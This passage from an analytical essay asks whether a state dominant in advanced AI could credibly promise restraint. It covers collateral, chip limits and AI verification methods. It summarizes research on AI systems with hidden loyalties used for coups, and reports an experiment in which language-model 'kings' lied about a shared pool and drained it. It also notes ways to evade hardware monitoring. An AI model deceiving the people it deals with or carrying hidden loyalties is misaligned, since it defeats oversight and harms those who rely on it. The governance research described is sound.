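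Measures that reduce the danger of war may also shorten that time. Mazarr wants the two governments to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to disperse and protect their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient. Both proposals would make a reckless attack less likely, but the leading side would have less reason to make concessions if its datacentres were safe. If the weaker side became equally resilient, it would need those concessions less.

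The table below gives a judgement on each source of leverage. A modest lead is one that rivals still have a realistic chance of closing, and a decisive lead is one that overcomes retaliation. Confidence is low for nuclear weapons because it is doubtful whether AI could produce a decisive lead against a nuclear state.

| Source of leverage | Likely fate under a modest lead | Likely fate under a decisive lead | Confidence |
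|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional retaliation | Weaker, though occupation would still be expensive | Mostly gone | Medium |
| Nuclear retaliation | Survives, with larger forces on higher alert | Gone, or too small to deter | Low |
| Trade, labour and markets | Survives, and foreign factories may gain value | Fades as the leader's own robots multiply | Medium |
| Minerals, energy and sites | Survives, and may grow | Lasts only where the leader can neither replace nor seize them | Low |
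| Willing compliance | Survives in part | Small, unless people can still offer something that AI cannot | Low |
| Siding with a rival | Survives while the rival stays close | Gone, because no rival can offer comparable help | High |
| Catching up technically | Survives, with a lag of months or a few years | Gone if the leader's AI improves itself faster than others can copy it | Medium |
| Sabotage or preventive attack | Strongest early, then shrinks as the leader protects its projects | Gone | High |

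## Could the dominant state's own institutions or wishes keep the promise?

If other states can no longer punish a hegemon for breaking its word, people inside it might still prevent the breach. Legislators could refuse to fund it, judges could forbid it, and soldiers could refuse to carry it out. The hegemon might also keep its word without any threat, because its people want to and can do so with little sacrifice.

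### How the English Crown became able to borrow

The best-known example of a government making its promises credible through its own institutions is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with his daughter Mary and her husband, William of Orange. Earlier Stuart kings had been unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. At the end of the year, he paid the interest but made the lenders renew the loan. They then received no interest for several years and did not get their principal back until 1628.

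North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that the settlement after 1688 made the government's promises believable. The king now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented the wealthy lenders. He could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan.

| Year | Government debt | Interest rate |
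|---|---|---|
| 1688 | About £1 million | 6 to 30 per cent, on small short-term loans |
| 1697 | Nearly £17 million | About 6 per cent |
| 1730s | About £50 million | 3 per cent |

In nine years the debt rose from 2 or 3 per cent of national output to about 40 per cent. North and Weingast give two reasons why the king kept to the arrangement. Parliamentary forces had already dethroned two kings, so he had to take the threat of removal seriously. He also gained from the bargain, because Parliament gave him enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France. North and Weingast think a king's concern for his reputation would not have been enough. A ruler fighting for survival cares little about borrowing in later years, so he is most likely to default when he most needs money.

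Lenders took longer to trust the new system than this account suggests. Sussman and Yafeh, in a paper also titled *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the risk premium on British debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688. Interest rates also moved with wars and political instability for much of the eighteenth century. Parliament's veto could stop the king from repudiating a debt, but it could not guarantee that Parliament would keep raising the taxes to repay it. The figures are therefore weaker evidence that lenders soon considered the government a safe borrower than that it could borrow far more.

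The threat of removal also came partly from abroad. William landed in 1688 with a Dutch army. North and Weingast suggest that a standing army under royal control might have led England towards absolute monarchy, as in France and Spain. James did have such an army, and it was larger than William's, but several of its senior officers deserted him. Parliament could replace the king partly because of the invasion and these desertions.

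### Who can punish a ruler?

A ruler who breaks the rules can usually survive the anger of one group if the others stay quiet. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats policing a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. Suppose a country has two groups, a protest succeeds only if both join, and each group loses 1 unit by joining. If the ruler takes 3 units from each, each should protest if it expects the other to. But the ruler can instead take 3 units from the first group and give 1 of them to the second. The second group would then lose by protesting, unless it feared becoming the next victim.

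Clear public limits make it easier for citizens to act together. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 set out abuses that would justify resistance, so that people who disagreed about much else could recognise the same breach. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) develop this idea into a general account of law, in which shared rules help ordinary people coordinate their responses to wrongdoing.

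A ruler may have more to fear from close supporters than from the public. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) models a leader who needs captains to fight off challengers and promises to pay them after each victory. Between battles he can rule without them, so he is tempted to keep the money.

In Myerson's numerical example, the ruler has an income of 90 a year and discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. A challenger with 30 captains arrives every five years on average. To match him, the ruler also needs 30 captains. Each will fight only if promised at least 2.5 a year, so the ruler has to pay them 75 of his 90.

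| What the ruler does | What follows | Value to the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the captains | He keeps 15 a year and has an even chance of winning each battle | 100 |
| Cheats, and they desert him at the next challenge | He keeps 90 a year until then | 360 |
| Cheats, and they depose him at once | He loses everything | 0 |

A ruler will cheat his captains if their only recourse is to desert him later. They can foresee this, so they will not fight for him. The ruler therefore gains by gathering them in a court where they can hear one another's complaints and remove him.

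This difference matters for a hegemon that has outgrown its rivals. Desertion is a threat only if another challenger is coming. Myerson shows that a leader who fears nothing worse than desertion can credibly promise his supporters only a limited share of his income. The limit is below 80 per cent if a challenger arrives every five years on average. By the same formula, it is below 17 per cent for one every century and below 2 per cent for one every thousand years. Supporters who can depose the leader themselves do not have to wait for a challenger, so they could restrain him even after every foreign rival had disappeared.

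Research on dictatorships also finds that institutions need power behind them. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, argue that a dictator shares power through a legislature or party only if his allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, argues that institutions restrain a leader only when they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens his potential challengers.

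As Lake noted, domestic constitutions have no outside enforcer either. Goldsmith and Levinson (2009), in *Law for States*, point out that people doubt international law for lacking an outside enforcer but rarely doubt constitutional law for the same reason. They quote the political theorist Stephen Holmes, who asked why "people with guns obey people without guns". Levinson (2024) develops the comparison at book length in *Law for Leviathan*.

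Constitutional law gives some hope for treaties. Presidents who lose elections usually leave office, and governments often obey courts that command no troops, so law can restrain a state without a higher power to enforce it. But a government that breaks its constitution still depends on the people it has wronged to pay taxes and staff its offices, and it seldom depends on foreigners in this way when it breaks a treaty.

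### When do these checks protect foreigners?

In Myerson's model, the ruler's bargain is with his captains and does not cover even the rest of his own population. Weingast's problem is also harder when the victims are foreign. If a government takes 3 from foreigners and gives 1 to its citizens, the citizens gain from the breach and need not fear being next. American courts, for example, enforced few promises to Native nations while settlers still wanted their land.

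Foreigners are safer when a breach would also hurt the dominant state's own citizens. Dutch investors held a substantial part of Britain's debt in the eighteenth century. Since British investors owned the same securities, Parliament could not easily default on the Dutch alone. Foreign exporters also benefited when the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, in cases that American businesses and states had brought to protect themselves.

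A promise of restraint is harder to link to citizens' interests in this way. If the hegemon seized another country's territory, the main losers at home would be firms that traded with that country and soldiers who had to occupy it. In 1795 the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that citizens who had to fight and pay for a war would hesitate to start one. That hesitation protects foreigners only as long as conquest burdens the conqueror's own people.

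Some citizens also object to mistreating foreigners on principle. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and then spent decades suppressing that of other countries. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that this campaign cost nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. They attribute it largely to a religious minority whose votes governments sometimes needed in Parliament. Some British voters thus acted for enslaved Africans, who had no vote. Britain still went to war with China in 1839 over the opium trade, so a strong moral movement on one issue did not make it considerate towards foreigners in general.

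### Do democracies keep their international commitments?

Evidence from alliances is mixed. In a 2003 article, *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Brett Ashley Leeds found that democracies were less likely than other states to abandon their allies in war. She also found that major powers were more likely to do so than smaller states, and that violations often followed changes in power or political institutions since the alliance began. A democratic hegemon whose power was growing rapidly would therefore have one trait associated with keeping promises and two associated with breaking them.

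In 2004, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion, finding that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid. They pointed to changing majorities, the weakness of elected governments that Roberts had described. The two studies measured reliability differently, and neither settles the question.

In a study published in 2000, Beth Simmons examined whether countries kept a promise to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments abroad. Countries with a strong rule of law complied more often, but after she controlled for the rule of law, more democratic countries complied somewhat less often. Voters may press a government to break a promise that has become painful at home, while independent courts may make breaking it harder.

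Democracies may also look reliable because they avoid treaties they do not expect to keep. Their record of keeping the treaties they do sign is therefore weak evidence of what they would do once a promise became inconvenient. All of these governments also had partners or rivals that could respond to a breach, so their records do not show the effect of domestic institutions alone.

### If AI replaced soldiers and officials

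Leaders have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup collapsed within days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly held back, and legislators voted within hours to end martial law.

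Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report, that advanced AI could remove this check. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey one person. An insider at an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty that remained after the government deployed them. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover, leaving far fewer people who might object or warn others.

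Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, similarly warns that focusing narrowly on relations between soldiers and politicians obscures newer means of coercion outside the military. For example, a government could use automated surveillance against its opponents without ordering troops onto the streets.

In Myerson's example, a ruler whose machines did the fighting would no longer need his 30 captains, so he would not have to pay them or listen to them, and they would lose their power to depose him. If no challenger could defeat the machines, he could keep all 90 a year for good, which is worth 1,800 at his discount rate, compared with 100 before.

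AI could also make repressive institutions easier to build. North and Weingast note that the central institutions English kings had used to enforce their seizures were destroyed in 1641, and that many groups would have opposed rebuilding them. In the past, a government building such institutions had to recruit and train thousands of officials, which gave opponents time to organise. A government with enough computers might need to do little more than change its software's instructions.

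Davidson and his co-authors propose several ways to preserve these checks. Developers could train their AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and let outsiders test the systems for hidden loyalties. Governments could require military AI to put the law above any individual's orders, buy it from several suppliers, and give legislatures and courts access to systems as capable as the executive's. Such rules would be easiest to adopt while leaders still depended on people who could insist on them.

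A rule that AI must obey the law will last only if somebody can stop a leader from retraining the systems or changing the law. By Myerson's reasoning, the people who control the computers, the model's weights or the power supply would need to be able to act together against the leader. They would also need some assurance that he could not replace them one by one.

Even if these measures protected citizens perfectly, they might do little for foreigners. An order to seize a foreign mine could still be lawful. Human soldiers have sometimes protected foreigners from their own side. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and a group of villagers they were about to kill, and asked the pilots of accompanying gunships to fly the villagers to safety. By then other soldiers had already killed hundreds of people, so this check is unreliable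 too. An army of obedient machines would lack it entirely, and citizens would have less reason to oppose a war in which none of them had to fight.

### When generosity is cheap

The hegemon might honour its promise simply because it is rich. The repeated-dealing formula assumed that the hegemon cares only about its own income and values each extra unit equally. Economists often assume instead that well-being, or utility, rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility. Giving away 10 out of 100 then reduces utility by ln(100) − ln(90), or about 0.105.

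| Income | Utility lost by giving 10 | Utility lost by giving 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.105 |

As the hegemon grows, giving other countries a fixed amount becomes almost no sacrifice, while giving them a fixed share of its wealth remains as hard as ever. The promise that is easiest to keep therefore leaves other countries further and further behind.

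Growth also reduces the temptation to take. Seizing 10 raises utility by 0.095 when the hegemon has 100, but by only 0.010 when it has 1,000. If the hegemon's people dislike breaking their word as much as losing 0.05 in utility, they will still seize the 10 in the first case but not in the second. A weak moral objection could therefore restrain a very rich state that felt no outside pressure.

To see how much such a state might give, suppose its people also care a little about foreigners. The hegemon chooses a gift g to maximise ln(Y − g) + w ln(y + g), where Y is its own income, y is the foreigners' income and w is the weight on foreigners' utility. It gives until the last unit is worth as much to it in foreign hands as in its own, so 1/(Y − g) = w/(y + g). The best gift is then g = (wY − y)/(1 + w), or zero if this is negative. The table uses w = 0.02 and y = 10.

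| Hegemon's income | Gift | Share of hegemon's income | Foreigners' income with the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 per cent | 10 |
| 1,000 | 9.8 | 1.0 per cent | 19.8 |
| 10,000 | 186 | 1.9 per cent | 196 |

If the hegemon cares very slightly about foreigners, its gifts eventually make them almost twenty times richer, although it never gives away as much as 2 per cent of its income. If it doesn't care about them at all, it gives nothing, however rich it becomes. If its people dislike the foreigners or fear what they would do with the money, it may refuse to give even a tiny share of its income.

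This argument fails if the hegemon's utility is linear in resources, meaning that every extra unit is worth as much as the last. Giving away 10 units then lowers its utility by 10, however rich it is. If it puts a weight of 0.02 on each unit that foreigners receive, it would always prefer to keep the unit. A state might behave this way if it had aims without a natural limit, such as building ever more computers or settling as much of space as possible. A state racing a near-equal rival might too, because any resources it gave away could decide the race.

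Foreign aid gives some idea of how governments behave as they grow richer. Between the early 1960s and the early 2020s, income per person in the main donor countries roughly tripled. The amount of aid they gave rose a great deal, but its share of their national income fell from about half a per cent to a little over a third of a per cent. Much of the aid also served the donors' own interests, such as rewarding allies during the Cold War, so these figures overstate how much they gave out of goodwill.

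### What people do when nobody can punish them

In a dictator game, an experimenter gives one player some money and lets that player decide how much to share with another, who has no say. Christoph Engel combined the results of more than 600 versions of this experiment in a 2011 meta-analysis, *Dictator Games*. On average, the dictators gave away 28 per cent. About 36 per cent gave nothing, 17 per cent split the money equally and 5 per cent gave it all away.

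These results show that many people share when they do not have to, but how much they share depends on the situation. Dictators gave more to recipients who seemed deserving, and less when they had earned the money themselves. A country that had built the first superintelligent AI would probably think it had earned the proceeds. A hegemon can also usually take as well as give. When John List let dictators do either, far fewer gave anything and many took money from the other player.

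Respect for ownership can be a stronger restraint than generosity. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes a 2011 experiment in which James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker tested this. Four people played once, and one, the "king", moved last and could take everything left in a common fund. In one version, all $120 belonged to the group from the start. In the other, each player began with $30 and chose how much to contribute. The payoffs were equivalent, but kings took $18.16 on average in the first version and $0.63 in the second. By analogy, a hegemon might respect other countries' existing territory more than their claim to a new common resource, such as minerals in space.

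These experiments are weak evidence about states. The players were individuals dividing small sums, often with a researcher watching, whereas a government gives away its citizens' money and has to answer to them. Experiments have given mixed results on whether small teams are more or less generous than individuals. Nobody has tested whether a person would share power over the future of the world.

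### Language models as bosses and kings

Borah turned the king experiment into a longer game for language models. Four copies of the same model drew on a shared pool that began at $120. Ordinary players could each take up to $30 a round. Whatever they left doubled, up to $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. Taking $3 from the pool gave a player $1 and reduced each player's return from it that round by $0.75, so the player gained a net $0.25 while the other three together lost $2.25.

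The game lasted up to 12 rounds. Borah ran each version five times with each of 11 models, then measured how much less often the pool survived to the end than it did with four equal players.

| Dominant player | Extra power | Average fall in the survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boss | Moves last, after seeing what the others took, but can take at most $30 | 34.5 per cent |
| King | Moves last and can take everything that is left | 72.7 per cent |
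| King who can lie | Also tells the others how much is in the pool | 87.3 per cent |

Results differed greatly between models. With GPT-4o, the pool survived every game with a boss or an honest king, and three of five with a king who could lie. With GPT-5, it survived every game with a boss and none with either kind of king. In the six models Borah examined for lying, kings misreported the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made little difference in the two models he tested.

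The result is better evidence about shortsightedness than about generosity. A king who took the whole $120 in the first round would earn $40 and end the game. If nobody took anything for 12 rounds, each player would earn $360. The king still needed the pool, so self-interest alone should have preserved it until near the end. The six models he tested on this choice picked the patient strategy in at least 92 per cent of separate questions about it, so many of them failed to act on what they could work out. A hegemon might likewise destroy an arrangement that benefited it.

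Five runs per model is a small sample, and the players could not negotiate, form alliances or punish anyone. None of the models is among the strongest of late 2026. The study therefore provides very little evidence about governments, and only a little more about AI systems that might one day advise them.

In the runs shown for GPT-4o and o3, two of the more restrained models, the king took very little in the early rounds but a large share in the last, when it no longer needed the pool to survive.

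## Can collateral or technology replace the leverage of weaker states?

A hegemon that will later be able to break its word without penalty can try to bind itself while it still has a reason to. It might put up collateral, which it would forfeit if it broke its promise, or use technology to make breaking the promise difficult or impossible. Patell and Guest examine both options for the United States, in the case where its rivals fear that advanced AI will let it destroy their sovereignty.

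### Why today's reassurance may not last

Any reassurance that the United States gives now has to remain convincing after its power has grown, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Restraint towards countries that can retaliate is poor evidence of how a government will treat them once they cannot. Growth also makes a fixed penalty smaller relative to the economy. A forfeit of $1 trillion is about 3 per cent of annual American output today, but it would be 0.3 per cent if the economy grew tenfold, and the gains from dominating other countries might have grown too.

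A government's leaders or aims can also change, which adds to the difficulty. Most models of signalling leave out this "type shift" because they assume a state's "type", here how much it would want to exploit a decisive lead, is fixed. Nobody in office has ever held power on this scale, so a leader's record offers little guidance on how they would use it.

An appendix to the paper shows when this doubt would lead to war. Suppose a war would do the rival 100 units of harm and American domination would do it 500. If a restrained government has a probability p of turning aggressive before it gains its lead, waiting does the rival 500p units of harm on average. The rival does better to attack if p is above 20 per cent, even if it is sure that the present government is sincere.

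A large enough penalty would avoid this problem, because even an aggressive government would then keep the promise. The penalty would fail only if later leaders valued domination more than anyone had allowed for.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Following the political scientist Kai Quek, Patell and Guest distinguish four ways a state can make a promise credible. It pays a sunk cost when it spends something now that it cannot recover, whatever it does later. It pays an instalment cost when it takes on a future expense that it will owe whether or not it keeps its promise, such as the upkeep of a base abroad. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a loss only if it breaks its promise. It pays a reducible cost when it spends something at the start that it can recover by keeping its promise.

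The example below uses their model with invented numbers. A war would reduce each side's payoff by 100. Domination would be worth 500 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The table gives the American payoffs if the rival accepts the signal and does not attack.

| Signal | Either government, if it keeps the promise | Aggressive government, if it dominates |
|---|---|---|
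| Sunk or instalment cost of 60 | −60 | 440 |
| Tied hands, with a penalty of 300 | 0 | 200 |
| Tied hands, with a penalty of 600 | 0 | −100 |
| Reducible cost of 600 | 0 | −100 |

Sunk costs fail because an aggressive government can match any sacrifice a restrained one would make. It would give up as much as 600 for the chance to dominate later, whereas a restrained government would give up no more than 100, the amount it would lose from the war. Instalment costs have the same defect, since the government owes them whether or not it dominates.

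At least in the basic version of the model, tied hands and reducible costs work by making the government's character irrelevant, and do not reveal it either. With a penalty of 600, even the aggressive government does better by keeping its word, but with a penalty of 300 it would still choose to dominate.

Governments usually commit themselves by making promises in public, so that breaking them damages their reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this penalty would be large enough. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary and made the country stronger. Foreign governments punish broken promises in later dealings, but a dominant United States might not need those dealings. Some penalty would remain, because ruling over resentful countries could be less attractive than prospering alongside them.

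Congress could make a surprise attack harder by insisting on being consulted first, though older proposals may not cover attacks by AI weapons. A bill introduced in 2014 applied to combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An attack by automated systems might involve no soldiers and end within a day.

### How much collateral would a promise need?

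The repeated-dealing formula shows how large the collateral would have to be. Let H be the value that the hegemon forfeits, once, when it breaks its promise. Keeping the promise is still worth (c − s)/(1 − δ). Breaking it is now worth c + δd/(1 − δ) − H. The hegemon keeps its promise as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second, so the largest transfer it can credibly promise is:

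s = δ(c − d) + (1 − δ)H

With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, collateral supports a yearly transfer of only a tenth of its value, because the hegemon would lose the collateral once but owes the transfer every year.

| Hegemon's income (c) | Promised transfer (s) | Weaker states' leverage (c − d) | Collateral needed (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 18 | 10 | 90 |
| 100 | 18 | 0 | 180 |
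| 1,000 | 180 | 0 | 1,800 |

When the weaker states have no leverage, the hegemon's collateral has to be worth as much as its whole promise. If it promises to pay 18 a year forever, starting now, the promise is worth 180, so it has to put up exactly 180. It could just as well pay the 180 immediately and owe nothing. Collateral is better than payment in advance only if the hegemon can keep using the asset, or if it has promised to refrain from something, since nobody can refrain in advance. For example, if seizing its neighbours' territory would bring in an extra 60 a year forever, a promise not to do so would require collateral of at least 600.

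In the last row, the promise is a fixed share of a growing income. The hegemon has become ten times richer, so it needs ten times as much collateral to promise the same 18 per cent. Its entire future income is worth 10,000, so it would have to put 18 per cent of its wealth at risk.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could add to the collateral as its economy grows. But only the existing collateral secures its promise to do so. Suppose the hegemon has put up 180 when its income jumps from 100 to 1,000. Raising the collateral to 1,800 would bind it to payments worth 1,800, while refusing would forfeit only 180, so it will refuse unless other states still have some leverage.

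The alternative is to use collateral whose value keeps pace with growth. Patell and Guest mention prized historical artefacts, which would stay scarce however productive AI became. A country might feel the loss of its founding documents keenly, but it is hard to believe the loss would outweigh control of the world.

### Who would hold the collateral?

If the hegemon gets its collateral back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to break its word. The delay might still be useful. If the holder kept the assets until some years after the United States had reached an agreed level of AI, its rivals would have time to develop their own AI or negotiate a new international order.

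Patell and Guest's other solution is to use an asset that the United States could leave abroad indefinitely and still benefit from. It could house many AI chips in a country over which it had little control, and run them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

The value of such chips as collateral depends on how long the United States would take to replace them. Suppose the chips produced 180 of the country's yearly income of 1,000. If it could never replace them, losing them would cost it 1,800. If it could replace them within a year, it would lose about 180 in income, plus the price of the new chips. Chips also age quickly, so a cluster that was valuable when the host received it might be a trivial part of American computing power five years later.

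A hegemon with decisive military superiority might also take its collateral back. If it had a 90 per cent chance of recovering the assets intact, it would expect to lose only a tenth of their value. Securing a transfer of 18 a year would then take collateral of 1,800 instead of 180. As a partial remedy, Patell and Guest propose that the holder destroy the assets as soon as it notices an attack. The hegemon would then have to overcome its victim and the holder at once, which is harder than overcoming the victim alone.

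This remedy requires the holder to be willing to act. Once the attack has begun, destroying the chips would not benefit the holder and might make it the next target. The holder also has to be trustworthy before any attack. Kletzer and Wright's objection to the foreign bank applies here, since a holder that nobody can punish might keep the assets or demand favours for returning them. A holder that could destroy the chips but not operate them would have less to gain by keeping them, though it could still threaten to destroy them.

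Russia's foreign reserves are a rough precedent. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion that its central bank held abroad. The money had not deterred the invasion, but nobody had told Russia beforehand that it would lose the reserves if it invaded, and its foreign minister said afterwards that no one had predicted the freeze. An asset held abroad is more likely to deter if both sides have agreed in advance exactly which actions would forfeit it.

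### Taking the option away

The hegemon could try to make a breach impossible rather than expensive. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. A guarantee that worked would solve both the power shift and type shift problems, because neither wealth nor new leaders would make a breach possible again.

One proposal is to train AI systems to respect treaties or other countries' sovereignty. Developers already publish model specifications, which describe how they want their systems to behave, and these could include a rule against helping to subjugate another country. But training does not reliably produce the intended behaviour, and anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, can cheaply retrain it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that if a commitment depends on an agent's weights, its user can shut the agent down. Instead of retraining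 an AI that refused its order, a hegemon could likewise simply switch it off and use one that obeyed.

Another proposal is to build limits into the chips so that they could not train or run systems with particularly threatening abilities. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the most flexible version would take several years to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most international proposals rely on mechanisms, such as meters built into chips, that do not yet work well enough for governments to depend on.

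In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can be used only for defence because they will not fire until their sensors detect an attack. The hegemon would have an incentive to trick the sensors into detecting a false attack, and its rivals would have an incentive to hide a real one. A geographical limit would be simpler, because a missile that disables itself outside a fixed area needs to detect only its own location. Either kind of weapon would reassure rivals only if it made up most of the hegemon's arsenal. Governments already put electronic locks on nuclear weapons, but these locks prevent unauthorised use and do not restrict the government itself.

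The hegemon could also connect its own assets to a trigger that would disable them if it struck first, for example by cutting the power to its military datacentres. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 and the sanctions formally returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A physical switch would not depend on other governments' cooperation in this way, but it could disarm an innocent country after a false alarm.

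Each device leaves the hegemon some way round it.

| Device | What rivals would have to verify | How research could get round it | How new systems could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI trained to respect sovereignty | That nobody has retrained the copies in use | The AI helps with ordinary science, which people then turn into weapons | The hegemon trains a model without the rule |
| Limits built into chips | That all large clusters use such chips, with the limits intact | Permitted work still leads to new weapons | The hegemon makes chips without the limits |
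| Defensive-only weapons | That nobody has altered the locks or can deceive the sensors | New kinds of weapon have no locks | The hegemon builds ordinary weapons again |
| Automatic loss of assets | That the trigger works and controls something the hegemon needs | The trigger fails to recognise an unfamiliar kind of attack | The hegemon comes to rely on assets outside the trigger's reach |

Dual-use research may be the hardest of these problems. An AI that refuses to design a weapon could still discover a new material or a better way to control drones, either of which could have military uses. To prevent this, the hegemon would have to bar its AI systems from a great deal of useful science, and would lose much of the benefit of having them.

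Successor models raise a similar difficulty, because AI systems help to build the next generation. Patell and Guest consider a rule requiring each system to refuse to work on any successor that does not follow the same rule. They doubt that anyone could make this reliable over many generations. If someone did, people might be unable to correct a mistake in the rule, and a government could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

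### What can inspectors check so far?

Researchers published detailed plans in 2025 for verifying agreements on AI, and in 2026 they designed and tested some of the parts. They have made the most progress with computers that a government has disclosed.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of a single AI chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Software that had learned the pattern of the declared work looked for anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the periods in which the chip was secretly training a model, including when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The operator could defeat the method by corrupting the original recordings, possibly without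 the inspector noticing. The result is also early, because the test used a very small model.

The two sides also need equipment that neither has to take on trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a datacentre. An inspector could later ask to see the data behind any fingerprint, in a facility that kept the contents confidential. Checking 3,200 records at random would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

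Neither method can find a datacentre that the hegemon has not declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how easily such a datacentre could escape notice, measuring its size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Size of datacentre | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Large cooling equipment, which satellites usually reveal |
| 1,000 H100s | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
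| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A government that tried hard to conceal its computers might hide more. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that inspectors could not fully rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. Outsiders can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. Most of the rest are probably traceable too, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. The problem grows every year because more efficient software lets a smaller secret site do the same damage.

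Inspectors could avoid some of this searching if they tracked every new chip from the factory onwards. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so this looks feasible today. But tracking would not find chips the hegemon hid before it began.

These methods also fall far short of what a promise of restraint requires. An inspector who knows that a cluster is serving customers rather than training a new model still does not know whether the model being served would help attack another country. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after inspectors find a violation. Without leverage, weaker states might detect a hegemon's breach immediately but have no way to respond.

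Governments have only begun to discuss these matters. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on what they called "super intelligence" and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Two months later, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) argued that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of shared risks.

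### Does the leverage disappear or change hands?

Some person or government must be able to enforce each of these arrangements after the shift in power. That enforcer then has leverage over the hegemon, even if the countries the hegemon promised to protect have none.

| Device | Who would have the leverage | When it has to be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Voters, legislators and any foreign partners the hegemon still needs | Before the shift, while a broken promise would still hurt |
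| Chips or money abroad | The holder, if it can keep or destroy them despite an attack | Before the shift |
| AI trained to respect sovereignty | Whoever can stop the hegemon from retraining or replacing it | Before the shift, and again with every new model |
| Limits built into chips | Whoever controls the keys and the chip factories | Before the hegemon has many unrestricted chips |
| Defensive-only weapons | Whoever can prevent it from altering them or building others | Before it has an effective first strike |
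| Automatic loss of assets | Whoever controls the trigger and its sensors | Before the shift |

A device that nobody could switch off, retrain or rebuild would replace leverage, but none of the proposals comes close to that. They can still be useful if they move leverage to someone better able to use it. A country with no army could gain some protection from a host that controls a large share of the hegemon's computers. The hegemon's own engineers could protect foreigners if they were able and willing to keep a safeguard in place, although domestic checks of this kind often leave foreigners out.

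The hegemon must agree to all of these devices, so they have to be in place while its rivals can still threaten it or offer it something. After that, it has no reason to send its chips abroad or let inspectors into its factories. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the more drastic measures today, and are not sure that it should. The danger of a preventive war might persuade it later, but the technology would have to be ready by then.

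An AI system might in principle serve as the enforcer. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, considers an arbitrator AI that several parties build together to judge whether each of them intends to keep its commitments. If the builders had similar abilities, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. The arbitrator would have to stay far more capable than any of them, so they would have to keep adding to its computing power as they improved their own systems. A hegemon already far ahead could outgrow the arbitrator or rig it. Leskelä also thinks that AI systems are least likely to be able to read one another's intentions when their abilities differ greatly.

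If the parties also gave such an arbitrator weapons to enforce its judgements, they would create the sovereign that Hobbes recommended. It could hold even the strongest state to its word. But the states would then depend on the arbitrator to follow its rules, because no higher authority could make it do so.

### When a state's survival is at stake

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) doubts that any commitment device could be strong enough to hold a state to its word. Such a device changes what a state gains from breaking an agreement, and the paper argues that no realistic device could outweigh a state's interest in its own survival. It favors an agreement that nobody will build superintelligence, with inspections to verify compliance.

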